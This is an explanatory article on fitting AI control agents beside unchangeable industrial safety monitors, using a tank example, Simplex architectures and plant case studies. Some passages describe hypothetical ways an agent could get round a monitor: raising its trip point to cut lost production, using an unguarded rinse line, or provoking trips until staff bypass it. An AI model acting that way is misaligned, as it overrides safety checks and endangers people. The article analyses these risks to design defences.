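# Adding an AI agent beside a fixed safety monitor that cannot be changed

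## What a fixed safety monitor is, and what changes when an AI agent joins it

A safety monitor is a device or program that watches a process for signs of danger and intervenes according to its own rules when it detects them. Chemical plants, lifts, trains, aircraft and cars all have safety monitors. Many were installed long before anyone considered letting AI control the same equipment, and engineers who now add an AI system often cannot change the monitor. They can only adapt the AI system and its surroundings to work with it.

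The controlled process is the thing that can cause harm, such as a tank, a vehicle or a computer network. The hazard is the event the monitor exists to prevent, such as an overflow or a collision. The agent is the newly added AI system that chooses actions. It may be a controller that learned its behaviour in simulation, or a language model that issues commands through software. The monitor is the installed safety system. It is usually fixed-logic, meaning it follows rules that do not change with experience.

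The process industries have an established form of monitor, the safety instrumented system. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes it as a chain in which sensors measure the process, a logic unit compares the measurement with a preset value, and final elements such as valves act on the result. An ordinary control system, which ideally shares no parts with this chain, handles normal operation. Designers normally build the control system for flexible operation and high production rather than to prevent accidents, according to *Functional safety*, a guidance page of the British Health and Safety Executive. An AI agent would typically take over some of the control system's production work.

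The monitor and the control system act on the same process. In Lundteigen's example of a pressurised tank, a "high" set point triggers an alarm, and at a higher one, "high-high", the logic unit closes a shutdown valve. Each time the monitor has to act to prevent the hazard is called a demand. The standards set the boundary between low and high demand at one a year, so the designers of many plant monitors expected them to act very rarely. Control and protection are not always separate. Lundteigen notes that in railway signalling and machinery, the safety functions are part of normal operation, and there is no separate control system whose work an agent could take over.

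### Four ways to step in

A monitor can give a warning, as a car does when it chimes because the driver has not fastened the seat belt. The car still drives. Because an alarm leaves every action available, its effect depends on who receives it. A person in the control room hears the alarm, but it affects an agent only if someone has connected it to the agent's inputs.

A monitor can also remove an option, as when a microwave oven will not start while its door is open. Engineers call this an interlock. *Control systems*, technical guidance from the regulator HSE, describes interlocks as self-resetting by nature, so the oven can be started once someone shuts the door.

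Automatic emergency braking works differently because it replaces an action. The car brakes even while the driver is pressing the accelerator. This is an override, and it means the proposed action, which the driver or agent asked for, can differ from the executed action, which is what happens after the monitor's check.

A trip is an override that shuts the process down and keeps it off for a time. A household circuit breaker, for example, cuts the current and leaves it off until somebody resets it. HSE advises against trips that reset themselves unless there is adequate justification.

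Lundteigen lists cases where a trip can be dangerous. Some chemical processes have to run until a reaction is complete, because stopping halfway could cause a runaway. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches an airport, and an airbag that opens without a collision can make the driver lose control. An agent that provokes needless interventions may therefore create hazards as well as waste time.

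### Why the monitor stays as it is

Certification is the most common obstacle to changing a safety monitor in industry. Manufacturers usually certify their controllers, sensors and valves to IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and the installed system may then serve for 15 to 30 years with some upgrades. HSE expects plants to control every modification and to verify afterwards that the safety function and its reliability are intact. Even changing one threshold to suit a new agent would require the plant to go through this process again.

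Other monitors can't be edited because their logic is built from relays or compressed-air components, or sits in a sealed unit. Software can be hard to change because information about it is missing. *AMP*, a programme description from DARPA, the US defence research agency, covers industrial equipment, cars and aeroplanes that run code whose exact source version has been lost, or whose makers never documented how to build it. A monitor may also belong to someone else, such as a supplier, a grid operator or the owner of another car on the road.

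Saying that a monitor "cannot be changed" partly means that changing it would be expensive. DARPA (2025) reports that its programme produced small patches for old military software without the original source code, with strong guarantees that a patch leaves the system's functions unaffected. That guarantee suits the repair of a security flaw. But making the monitor tolerate an agent's manoeuvres would change its function, and whoever made the change would need a new safety argument.

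There is also good reason to leave the monitor alone, because a simple monitor outside the agent's control keeps safety decisions where engineers can check them. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued jointly with agencies from six other countries, advises that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants and infrastructure. The guidance covers AI agents too.

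### How this differs from a new safety layer or a human supervisor

In much research on safe AI control, the designers have an easier problem than with a fixed monitor, because they own the safety layer and can compute another if it blocks too much. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a safety layer, which they call a shield, from a written safety specification and a simplified model of the agent's environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or corrects an unsafe choice. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, survey many such designs, and *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) presents a more recent one.

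They can also aim for a layer that interferes as little as possible. The safe set consists of the states from which some choice of actions can avoid the hazard forever, and a permissive monitor intervenes only when an action would take the system out of that set. An installed monitor might not be permissive. Its designers may have set its limit at a round number with a generous margin, for a process run by a person or a conventional controller.

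Unlike a fixed-logic monitor, a human supervisor can ask why the agent wants to do something unusual and then allow it, but the monitor is faster and usually more dependable. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten, or one in a hundred where the design and training are exceptional. In the table that Lundteigen reproduces from IEC 61508, the lowest of four reliability grades allows fewer than one failure in ten demands, and the highest fewer than one in 10,000. People are also slower than automatic control, and CISA warns that problems with an AI system in direct control can escalate before operators notice them.

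The main difficulty with a fixed monitor is that engineers cannot design it and the agent together. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that complex systems often fail through unexpected interactions among components that are each working correctly. Their example of layered protection is a self-driving car with a separate emergency braking system. The car's main controller may correctly work out that a manoeuvre is safe but still have to choose a worse one, because the better one would trigger the brakes. They conclude that engineers must design the layers of such a system as a whole. When the monitor is fixed, engineers can adjust only the agent and what surrounds it. They then need to know how the agent, monitor and controlled process behave together, which tests of each alone may not reveal.

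An AI agent can affect a safety function even when its wiring is separate from the monitor's. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) uses a classification of AI systems by their relation to a safety function. It runs from A1, where the AI system makes automated decisions inside the safety system, to D, where it is separate enough to have no effect on the safety function. At level D, for example, a conventional controller runs the emergency shutdown while an independent AI system supplies extra information about the plant. An agent that opens and closes valves is harder to place at level D, because each of its actions moves the process towards or away from a state in which the monitor must act.

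### What the pair has to achieve

The monitor and agent together must still prevent the hazard. The agent must also complete its task, which needs a separate test. For example, a delivery robot that stops at every shadow avoids collisions but never delivers anything. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that a successful safety intervention does not guarantee that the task is complete.

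The remaining requirement is that the monitor's protection is no weaker than it was before the agent arrived. This is separate from preventing accidents, because a plant can go years without an accident while its protection weakens. If a monitor fails on one demand in a hundred, faces one demand a year, and has no other safeguard behind it, the hazard occurs about once a century on average. If an agent runs the process closer to the limit and causes a demand every month, the average interval drops to a little over eight years, even though the monitor has not changed. For this reason, HSE asks that failures of the ordinary control system should not produce demands at a rate that the protective system's designers did not anticipate. It also classes the use of a learning system for direct process control as novel and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks.

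An agent could weaken protection more directly, by corrupting a shared sensor or creating a way to bypass the monitor. CISA lists "safety-process bypasses" among the significant risks of bringing AI into industrial plants. It also says that integrating AI inevitably creates new failure states, which operators should include in their existing safety procedures.

### Reinforcement learning and a tank

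Many of these agents acquire their behaviour through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with a score. At each step the agent observes the state, a description of the process at that moment, and chooses an action. The process moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is a number that its designers have attached to the outcome. A policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected return as large as possible, where Alshiekh and colleagues define the return as

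R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 percent as much as an immediate one. The formula has no separate term for safety. Training gives the agent no reason to avoid a hazard unless the reward reflects that hazard or something outside the agent limits its actions.

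For example, an agent might set the inflow to a tank once a minute to keep the tank well filled.

| Part of the example | Value |
|---|---|
| Level | In percent; the tank overflows at 100 |
| Outlet | Drains 2 points a minute |
| Monitor | Reads the level once a minute and trips at 90 or above |
| Delay | The inlet closes one minute after that reading |
| Duration | The inlet stays shut for ten minutes |

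The agent's action is the inflow it requests, and its reward could be the level at each minute. The state has to include more than the level, because the same level can lead to different outcomes. At 80 percent, for example, the inlet may be free to open, or a trip may hold it shut for another six minutes.

Suppose the level is 85 and the agent asks for 5 points a minute, so that the tank gains 3. After one minute the monitor reads 88 and does nothing. After two it reads 91 and trips. The inlet closes at minute three, with the level at 94, and stays shut until minute thirteen, when the level is down to 74. The agent may go on proposing an inflow of 5 throughout, but the executed inflow is zero. (Readings of 90 or above during the shutdown do not extend it. The automatic restart is a convenience of the example, which a real plant would have to justify.)

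This monitor can trip when no overflow is coming, so it is not permissive. If the agent had cut the inflow to 1 point a minute just as the level reached 91, the tank would already have been emptying, but the monitor would still have tripped because it reads only the level. At an inflow of 5 points a minute, its one-minute delay left 6 points to spare, and a faster inflow would leave less.

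## What the monitor's guarantee assumes about the system it watches

Engineers can often prove that a safety monitor follows its specification. It is tempting to conclude that a verified monitor is safe with any agent, since it will stop whatever the agent gets wrong. The argument has four premises:

1. The monitor stops every action that leads out of the safe set.
2. Every action passes through the monitor.
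3. The monitor's readings are true.
4. Nothing can remove the monitor's authority to intervene.

If all four premises hold and the process starts inside the safe set, it never leaves, because each executed action keeps it inside. The premises do not refer to the agent's training, skill or aims, so the argument seems to work even for an agent that nobody understands.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider the inner workings of learned systems too opaque to justify high confidence, so they would surround such systems with simpler, conventionally engineered guards. They argue that this can give strong assurance for the whole system "with only weak assumptions on the behavior of AI and ML components". Even weak assumptions must hold, however, and the designers of an installed monitor made theirs years ago, about a different controller, and may never have written them down.

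### Whether the monitor stops every dangerous action

The tank's monitor trips at 90, but its readings are a minute apart and the inlet takes another minute to close. The inlet can therefore stay open for two minutes after the last reading below 90. If r is the net rise per minute, meaning the inflow minus the 2 points that drain away, the level always stays below

90 + 2r

The tank overflows at 100, so the monitor is guaranteed to prevent an overflow only if r is at most 5. When the outlet drains normally, that means an inflow of at most 7 points a minute.

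Suppose the plant's operators never filled the tank faster than a net 4 points a minute. The level would have stayed below 98, and the monitor could have prevented every overflow for twenty years. An agent whose reward is the level at each minute gains by filling faster, and it might choose a net rise of 6 points a minute. If the monitor reads 89 and then 95, it trips, but the level reaches 101 before the inlet closes. The tank overflows even though the monitor followed its specification.

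A few tests might not reveal the problem. At a rise of 6, a tank that reads 85 goes to 91 and then to 97, and the inlet closes in time. The tank overflows only if the last reading below 90 was 88 or more. If that reading is equally likely to be any level from 84 to 90, one trip in three comes too late. For a rise r between 5 and 10, the share of trips that come too late is (2r − 10)/r, so at 10 every trip does. An engineer who ran three tests at a rise of 6, from random starting levels, would have about a 30 percent chance of seeing no overflow.

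The operators kept the rise below 5 without needing to be told, either out of habit or perhaps because the old pump could not deliver more. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that accidents in complex systems often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly and overlooking the people and organisation around the machinery. The operators' slow filling helped protect the tank, although a drawing of the monitor would not have shown it. Verification researchers write such a condition into a contract, which states a component's guarantees and the assumptions they depend on.

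### Whether every action passes through the monitor

The tank's monitor can close only the main inlet. Suppose the agent also controls a rinse line that operators used only when the tank was nearly empty, and that this line adds 3 points a minute. When the level reaches 94, the monitor trips and closes the main inlet, but the rinse line keeps running. The outlet drains only 2 points a minute, so the level keeps rising by 1 point a minute and reaches 100 six minutes later, with the main inlet still shut.

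Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe a system made by their company, MSBAI, that builds in complete coverage from the start. Learned models propose actions, and a rules engine checks every consequential action against hard limits before it can reach a software tool or a piece of equipment. The rules engine has a "non-compensatory" veto, meaning that no expected benefit can make up for breaking a limit. They argue that sources in nuclear power, aviation and space are converging on an independent check of this kind, though they say these sources range from a proposed regulation to research papers and do not form a single certification regime.

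An older plant rarely has one gate that every command must pass. Its monitor acts only on the valves and motors connected to it, and the agent may have access to others. Even if every command did pass through one gate, someone would still have to decide which actions are consequential. A seemingly harmless action, such as postponing a maintenance job, could delay the yearly test of the monitor's own shutdown valve.

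Some routes may be hard to find. CISA warns that when suppliers are not transparent, an AI product can contain hidden functions that connect to outside systems or modify standard engineering workflows. It advises plants to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to describe AI features explicitly, and to keep control over turning those features off. Engineers at a plant with a fixed monitor would have to compare everything the agent can operate with everything the monitor can stop, and repeat the comparison whenever the agent gained a new tool.

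### Whether the readings are true

Suppose the tank's sensor drifts until it reads d points too low. The monitor then trips at a true level of 90 + d, and the condition for preventing an overflow becomes

r ≤ (10 − d)/2

If the sensor reads 4 points low, the highest safe rise falls from 5 to 3, so the operators' old rate of 4 is no longer safe. If it reads 10 points low, no rise is safe.

Sensor drift can also matter more after an agent takes over. An operator who keeps the tank at 70 leaves plenty of room for sensor error. An agent rewarded for a higher level has an incentive to hold the reading at 89, just below the trip point. If the sensor reads 11 points low, the true level is 100, and the tank overflows without tripping the monitor.

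Even a capable agent may not notice that something is wrong. Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, reports on a trial at RISE, a Swedish research institute, in which AI agents supervised a timber dryer in a simulated sawmill. The agents could diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits. When a moisture sensor gradually began to give wrong values, none of the AI models in the trial identified the fault. The false readings led to damaged timber in the simulation, and no alarm went off.

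The magazine does not name the models or give the number of runs, so we cannot tell from its report how often agents miss such faults. The trial also tested agents supervising a process without a separate safety monitor. The trial is still evidence against relying on an agent to catch a bad sensor that the monitor has missed.

Bad sensor readings are hard to detect partly because a number means little without context. Elektroniktidningen gives the example of a temperature of 50 degrees, which is normal in a timber dryer but could indicate a serious fault in a cooling system. RISE is therefore working on ways to label industrial data with what each sensor measures, its location, its unit and its plausible range. These labels should help an agent recognise an absurd value, but they may help less with slow drift, because a drifting reading can remain plausible for a long time.

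The trial is part of a larger project called OTTO, which the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova funds. The project runs until April 2029 and will include pilots in real environments, according to Vinnova's record *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026).

Comparing a reading with independent evidence is a more direct way to detect drift. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against alternative sensors, including vibration and temperature sensors and people's senses. In the tank, a simple program could compare the change in level with the flows in and out. If 4 points a minute flow in and 2 flow out, but the sensor shows the level rising by only 1, at least one instrument is wrong. Very slow drift would still be hard to distinguish from small errors in the flow meters.

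### Separate sensors, logic and valves

An agent and a monitor are independent, in the engineering sense, when no single fault can both cause a dangerous situation and stop the monitor from dealing with it. Engineers have to check this separately for the sensor, the logic and the valve.

Shared sensors can undo most of the benefit of a good monitor. Suppose faults in the control system would overfill the tank once in ten years, and the monitor fails on one demand in a hundred. If the two kinds of failure are independent, an overflow occurs about once in a thousand years, or 0.001 times a year. Now suppose the agent and the monitor use the same level sensor, which fails by reading far too low once in fifty years. The false reading causes the agent to overfill the tank and prevents the monitor from acting. The shared sensor adds 0.02 overflows a year, twenty times the original figure. A better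 logic unit or valve would not reduce that addition.

Giving the agent its own sensor solves this without altering the monitor. A separate program can then raise an alarm when the two sensors disagree.

The monitor's logic is separate only if the agent's software cannot slow or stop it. If both depend on the same computer or network, heavy use by the agent might delay the monitor's response. For the tank, one extra minute of delay would let the level rise for three minutes instead of two, lowering the highest safe rate of rise from 5 points a minute to about 3.3. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial equipment and that cloud connections can add delay.

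Separate hardware does not make two copies of the same program independent. Grosvenor and colleagues cite operating experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about several systems failing together is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs. Grosvenor and colleagues reason similarly that a learned model's confidence in its own answer can be useful evidence but not an independent check, because it has the same blind spots as the answer.

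The same problem arises with valves. If the agent regulates the inflow with the valve that the monitor closes in an emergency, a valve that sticks open can cause the overfilling and also prevent the monitor from stopping it. An agent that adjusts the valve every minute may wear it out sooner than operators who moved it a few times a day. With a separate shutdown valve, the monitor can still stop the flow when the agent's valve sticks.

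### Whether anything can remove the monitor's authority

A monitor that nobody can redesign may still have a reset button, an adjustable trip point or a bypass switch for maintenance. Its authority depends on who can use them. If an agent with access to engineering software raised the tank's trip point from 90 to 95, the fastest safe rise would drop to 2.5 points a minute. The agent might do this just to reduce lost production, treating the trip point as one more setting to adjust, while a hostile agent might look for such access deliberately.

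Outsiders could use the agent in the same way. CISA warns that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, model or software to bypass functional safety measures. The attacks it lists include prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a language model will read.

CISA prefers that the plant send data out to the AI system without giving the system standing access to the plant. That suits a system that only gives advice. An agent that sets the inflow must be able to send commands, but engineers can limit those commands to the inflow setting. CISA also advises recording the AI system's actions under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines, so that engineers can trace a changed setting to the agent.

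The plant's own staff may weaken the monitor too. If the agent causes a trip every day, and each trip stops the inflow for ten minutes, managers have a reason to ask for a higher limit or a temporary bypass. The agent could therefore lead people to change the monitor's settings even if it has no access to them itself.

### How the number of demands changes the risk

The agent also affects how often the monitor has to work. For a monitor that acts rarely, engineers estimate the frequency of the hazard by multiplying two numbers:

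hazards per year ≈ demands per year × probability of failure on demand

If the monitor has a 0.01 probability of failing each time it is needed, an agent that raises the number of demands on it from 0.1 to 1 a year also raises the estimated rate of hazards tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01 a year, even though nothing has broken.

The process-industry standard IEC 61511 sets the low-demand limit at one demand a year. Above that limit, engineers can no longer rely on simply multiplying the demand rate by the monitor's failure probability, because of how a typical monitor fails. A shutdown valve may stick open without anyone noticing until the next test or demand. Suppose such faults occur at a rate λ of 0.02 a year and the plant tests the monitor once a year. On average, a fault begins halfway between two tests and lasts half a year. The monitor is therefore out of action about 1 percent of the time,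 which gives the failure probability of 0.01.

The product is accurate when demands are much rarer than tests. When demands are frequent, several may fall within the same period of failure, and the product counts each one as a separate accident. In reality the first accident would reveal the fault, and the plant would repair it. If D is the number of demands a year, T is the time between tests in years, and demands arrive at random, a better estimate is

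hazards per year ≈ λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)]

The expression in square brackets is the probability that a demand arrives after the fault begins and before the next test finds it.

| Demands a year | Simple product | Better estimate | Hidden faults that meet a demand before the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00097 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0074 | 37% |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 92% |

At twelve demands a year, the product overstates the risk more than sixfold. Frequent demands are still harmful, because after a fault develops, a demand will nearly always come before the next yearly test, so the test gives the plant almost no protection. Above the low-demand limit, the standard rates a safety function by its dangerous failures per hour instead of its failure probability per demand. If the agent pushes the demand rate over that limit, the plant therefore needs a new calculation,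 even if the equipment is the same.

The better estimate applies only to faults that remain until someone finds and repairs them. Other failures can occur anew at each demand. With monthly demands, hidden valve faults would lead to the hazard about once in 55 years. If the monitor instead had a new one-in-a-hundred chance of failing at each demand, the hazard would occur about once in eight years. Overflows would be much more frequent in the tank that fills at 6 points a minute, because one trip in three comes too late. Twelve such demands a year would cause four overflows, and valve tests would not reveal the problem.

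### Adding a limiter

Engineers who cannot alter the monitor can put a limiter, a simple device or program that restricts the agent's commands, between the agent and the equipment. In the tank, a limiter that caps every requested inflow at 7 points keeps the net rise at 5 or below. The assumption behind the monitor's guarantee is then true whatever the agent proposes, as long as the sensor is accurate and the outlet works.

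A lower limit gives some protection if either condition fails. With an inflow of at most 5 points, the net rise is at most 3, which allows for a sensor that reads up to 4 points low. The same limit prevents an overflow at the first trip if the outlet is completely blocked. But the inlet would reopen ten minutes later, before the tank had drained, and the level could then pass 100. To prevent this, the limiter would also have to keep the inflow at zero after a trip until the level had fallen.

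The limiter can also reduce the number of demands. Suppose it allows a net rise of up to 5 while the level is below 85, and no more inflow than the outlet removes from 85 upward. Starting just below 85, the level can get close to 90 but cannot reach it, so the monitor never trips in normal operation. Only a fault in the outlet, the sensor or the limiter itself would cause a demand. The drawbacks are that the tank fills slightly more slowly and never goes above 90 percent.

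This version needs a level reading, whereas a fixed limit on the inflow does not. It should have its own sensor, because if it shared the monitor's, one drifting sensor would give both devices a wrong reading. The limiter must also be reliable, because the monitor's guarantee now depends on it. A narrower pipe would impose a fixed limit that no software could change. Either option modifies the plant and requires a safety review, but neither changes the monitor.

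Engineers could instead rely on tests in which the agent never exceeds 5 points a minute. This is weaker than a limiter because the agent may change. CISA recommends refining AI models with new plant data and warns that a model can become less accurate when production processes change. An agent that filled the tank at 4 points a minute in testing might fill it at 6 after an update.

### What guidance and industrial use add

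In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies recommend several measures that fit this approach. Operators should set safe operating bounds for their equipment and define thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people. They should test an AI system away from the live plant first, then on realistic systems that include physical hardware. For a fixed monitor, the most useful hardware test would include an identical monitor with its real delays.

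Returning control to a conventional system also assumes that the old controller can recover from the state the agent leaves. If the agent hands over the tank at a level of 89 and rising by 5 a minute, that may be a situation that never occurred when the old controller ran the process itself. Engineers would have to make sure that the agent stays within states from which the old controller can recover.

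CISA also advises limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays. A person could hardly approve an inflow every minute, but could approve the range the agent may choose from and any later change to that range.

Google described a system with two layers of safety limits in 2018, when it let AI control the cooling in some of its data centres. According to Google, the AI checked its choices against limits set by the operators, and the local control system then checked the resulting instructions against its own limits. Google said it deliberately kept the AI to a narrower operating range than necessary, which reduced the energy savings, but it still reported average savings of about 30 percent. Google owned both layers and could adjust either one, which an engineer with a sealed monitor cannot do.

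The Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia is closer to having a fixed monitor. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that the oil company Aramco and the automation company Yokogawa put several reinforcement-learning agents in control of a unit there that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa first trained the agents in a detailed simulator, where engineers tested how they handled disturbances and operating limits. It then introduced them one section at a time and connected them to the plant's existing control system, leaving the safety and interlock functions "fully intact".

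According to the companies' preliminary results, reported in the trade press, the unit uses 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5 percent less electricity. Operators also report that the process is steadier and that they intervene manually far less often.

Leaving the interlocks intact keeps the equipment the same, but the agents could still create faster disturbances or more frequent demands than the interlocks were built for. If the agents make the process steadier, the interlocks might well face fewer demands than before, and the plant would be better protected. To find out, the companies would need to compare how often the interlocks acted before and after the agents were added, and Engineer Live gives no such figures.

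## Who decides when the agent and the monitor disagree

Limiting the agent's commands makes conflicts with the monitor rarer but cannot rule them out. The agent may command more inflow just as the monitor commands none, and the valve can follow only one command. Arbitration is the rule or wiring that determines which command takes effect. Without a clear rule, a conflict can be fatal, as it was over Überlingen in 2002, when two aircraft collided after one crew followed its collision-avoidance system and the other followed air traffic control.

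Engineers can place the monitor after the agent so that it can block any of the agent's commands. They can also connect both to the same valve or brake and give one priority, hand the whole process from one controller to another, or turn one of the two systems off. When the monitor is fixed, they build the chosen arrangement into the equipment around it, such as the valves, the brakes and the electronics that drive them.

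### One valve or two

Suppose the tank's inlet pipe has two valves, one after the other. The agent operates one and the monitor operates the other. Water flows only while both are open, so the monitor can stop the flow whatever the agent does. Engineers call this a series arrangement, and it needs no software to compare the two commands.

Suppose there is only one valve, and it acts on whichever command arrived last. The agent's software repeats the agent's last request every second, while the monitor sends a command to close once a minute. In the earlier example, the agent asks for 5 points a minute, the monitor reads 91, and the valve closes a minute later with the level at 94. One second after that, the agent's repeated request opens the valve again. The valve is shut for only one second in every sixty, and the tank overflows about two minutes later. This can happen even when no part has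 failed and the agent is not working against the monitor.

A priority rule would prevent this. The valve's controller could store the monitor's command and ignore the agent until the monitor withdraws the command. Or it could use the lower of the two requested inflows, which gives the same result whatever order the commands arrive in. But either rule makes the controller part of the safety function, and a fault there could let the agent's command through.

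With two valves in series, either the agent or the monitor can stop the flow, but both valves must be open for anything to flow. This suits a tank that might overflow. If the hazard were overheating and the safe response were to open a cooling line, the agent could block the monitor by leaving its own valve shut. The plant would then need two parallel cooling lines, each with enough capacity on its own, with the agent controlling one and the monitor the other.

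Railways use a series arrangement in daily service. The European Train Control System (ETCS) calculates the highest speed at which a train can still stop within the distance it has permission to travel, and brakes the train if it exceeds that speed. A separate system, automatic train operation, does the driver's accelerating and braking. ETCS supervises this system much as it would a human driver, and the system cannot release brakes that ETCS has applied. Trains on the Thameslink route through central London have run this way since 2018, with a driver in the cab. Driving a train is a separate job from signalling, so Lundteigen's point that signalling has no separate production controller holds only for the signalling itself. Trains also suit a simple rule, because they cannot steer and stopping is usually safe.

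### Correcting an action or replacing it

A device placed after the agent can change commands as well as block them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes devices that make the proposed action of a pilot or an unverified controller safe, changing it only as much as safety requires. The limiter that caps the tank's inflow at 7 points a minute works this way, whereas the installed monitor can only shut the inlet.

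*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* is a method for finding hazards in how a system is controlled, and *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) applies it to an aircraft controller. The paper distinguishes filtering, which makes small corrections to a command, from switching, which carries out a planned safety manoeuvre and then returns control. A latched device keeps control longer, until the process meets set criteria.

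Hobbs and colleagues describe how an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which carries out a planned manoeuvre, rescued an F-16 fighter in May 2016. The student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The pilot did not respond to the cockpit warnings or the instructor's radio calls. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

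A warning could not have saved that pilot. But deciding what should control the aircraft was easy, because nobody was deliberately flying it. An agent that has chosen an unusual manoeuvre, by contrast, will probably keep requesting it.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change the controller in front of the safety device without verifying the device again. This is a large advantage for an agent that receives frequent updates. They add that the device is meant to increase confidence in safety, but that designers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

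### How the Simplex architecture switches controllers

The best-known way to switch between controllers is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating control software while the system was running. Both tasks are similar to adding an agent to an existing plant.

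Simplex has an untrusted controller, which here would be the agent, and a trusted controller that is simpler and that engineers have verified. A decision module chooses between them. It relies on the trusted controller's recoverable region, the set of states from which that controller can keep the system safe from then on. In each control period, which may be a fraction of a second:

1. The agent reads the state and proposes an action.
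2. The decision module predicts where that action would take the system by the next period.
3. If the predicted state is inside the recoverable region, the action goes ahead.
4. If it is outside, the trusted controller takes over immediately, while the system is still inside.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, express this as a formula. Let s be the current state, a the agent's action, and f(s, a) the state that follows. Let β(s) be the action the trusted controller would choose, and R its recoverable region. R contains no unsafe states, and it has the property that

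if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R

The module executes the agent's action a only if f(s, a) is in R, and otherwise switches to the trusted controller. A system that starts in R therefore stays there whatever the agent proposes.

Their example is a ground rover whose trusted controller does nothing but brake as hard as it can. At speed v and maximum deceleration A, the rover needs a distance of

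v² / (2A)

to stop, and its state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is farther away than that. Take a rover that travels at 2 metres a second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and checks five times a second. It needs 1 metre to stop. With an obstacle 1.5 metres ahead, the agent may hold its speed, because the rover will still have 1.1 metres left at the next check. Holding speed again would leave only 0.7 metres, so the trusted controller brakes at the 1.1-metre mark and stops the rover 10 centimetres short.

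The module's decision depends on the proposed action as well as the state. If the agent had proposed to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared when the obstacle was 1.5 metres away, the rover would have had 1.08 metres left at the next check but would have needed 1.21 metres to stop. The module would therefore have switched straight away. The tank's monitor reads only the level, so it cannot take the proposed action into account.

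Simplex can still interfere more than necessary. A rover 0.7 metres from the obstacle might be able to steer around it, so that state may belong to the safe set, but a trusted controller that only brakes cannot recover from it. A more capable controller enlarges the recoverable region and so gives the agent more freedom, but it is also harder to verify.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, proposes rejecting any command that might lead to instability and otherwise giving it "the benefit of doubt". Sha explains that the module does not try to judge whether an action is good because a control command often has no test for that. By contrast, if a fast but unverified program sorts a list, a simple program can check that the items are in order, and a slow, verified program can sort the list if they are not.

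His example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and new to that aircraft, while its secondary controller builds on control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the 777 within the conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable. A plant could use the agent as its normal controller and its old controller as the secondary one. The old controller would take over before the level reached the trip point, and the fixed monitor would act only if that failed.

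### What can go wrong with a switch

The recoverable region is only as accurate as the model used to calculate it. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that Simplex handles software failures well but may not work after a physical failure, because the damaged system behaves differently from the one its designers analysed. If the rover's brakes lose half their force, it needs 2 metres to stop instead of 1. The module would still switch 1.1 metres from the obstacle, and the rover would hit it at about 1.3 metres a second. A fixed monitor that assumes a working outlet has the same weakness.

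A sudden change of controller can also cause trouble of its own. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of pacemakers, which are sensitive to very small changes in control. It proposes a weighted combination of the two outputs:

output = w₁ × (untrusted controller) + w₂ × (trusted controller)

In ordinary Simplex, the weights on the two controllers' commands switch from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, while the proposed version adjusts the weights to blend the commands. Blending may suit a heater or a pump, where a setting halfway between two others is usually reasonable. It suits a vehicle less well, because if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle into the tree.

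*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use. With a fixed monitor, they have to do this without access to the monitor's logic, and perhaps without a full description of it.

### When the agent gets control back

In the traditional form of Simplex, according to Phan and colleagues, the trusted controller stays in charge permanently once it has taken over. This latch is simple and safe, but after one bad proposal the plant gets no further benefit from the agent.

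Returning control as soon as the danger has passed can cause repeated trips. Suppose the tank's inlet reopened once the level read below 90. An agent that still asked for 5 points a minute would bring the level back to the trip point within a minute or so. The valve would keep opening and closing, and each trip would be another demand on the monitor.

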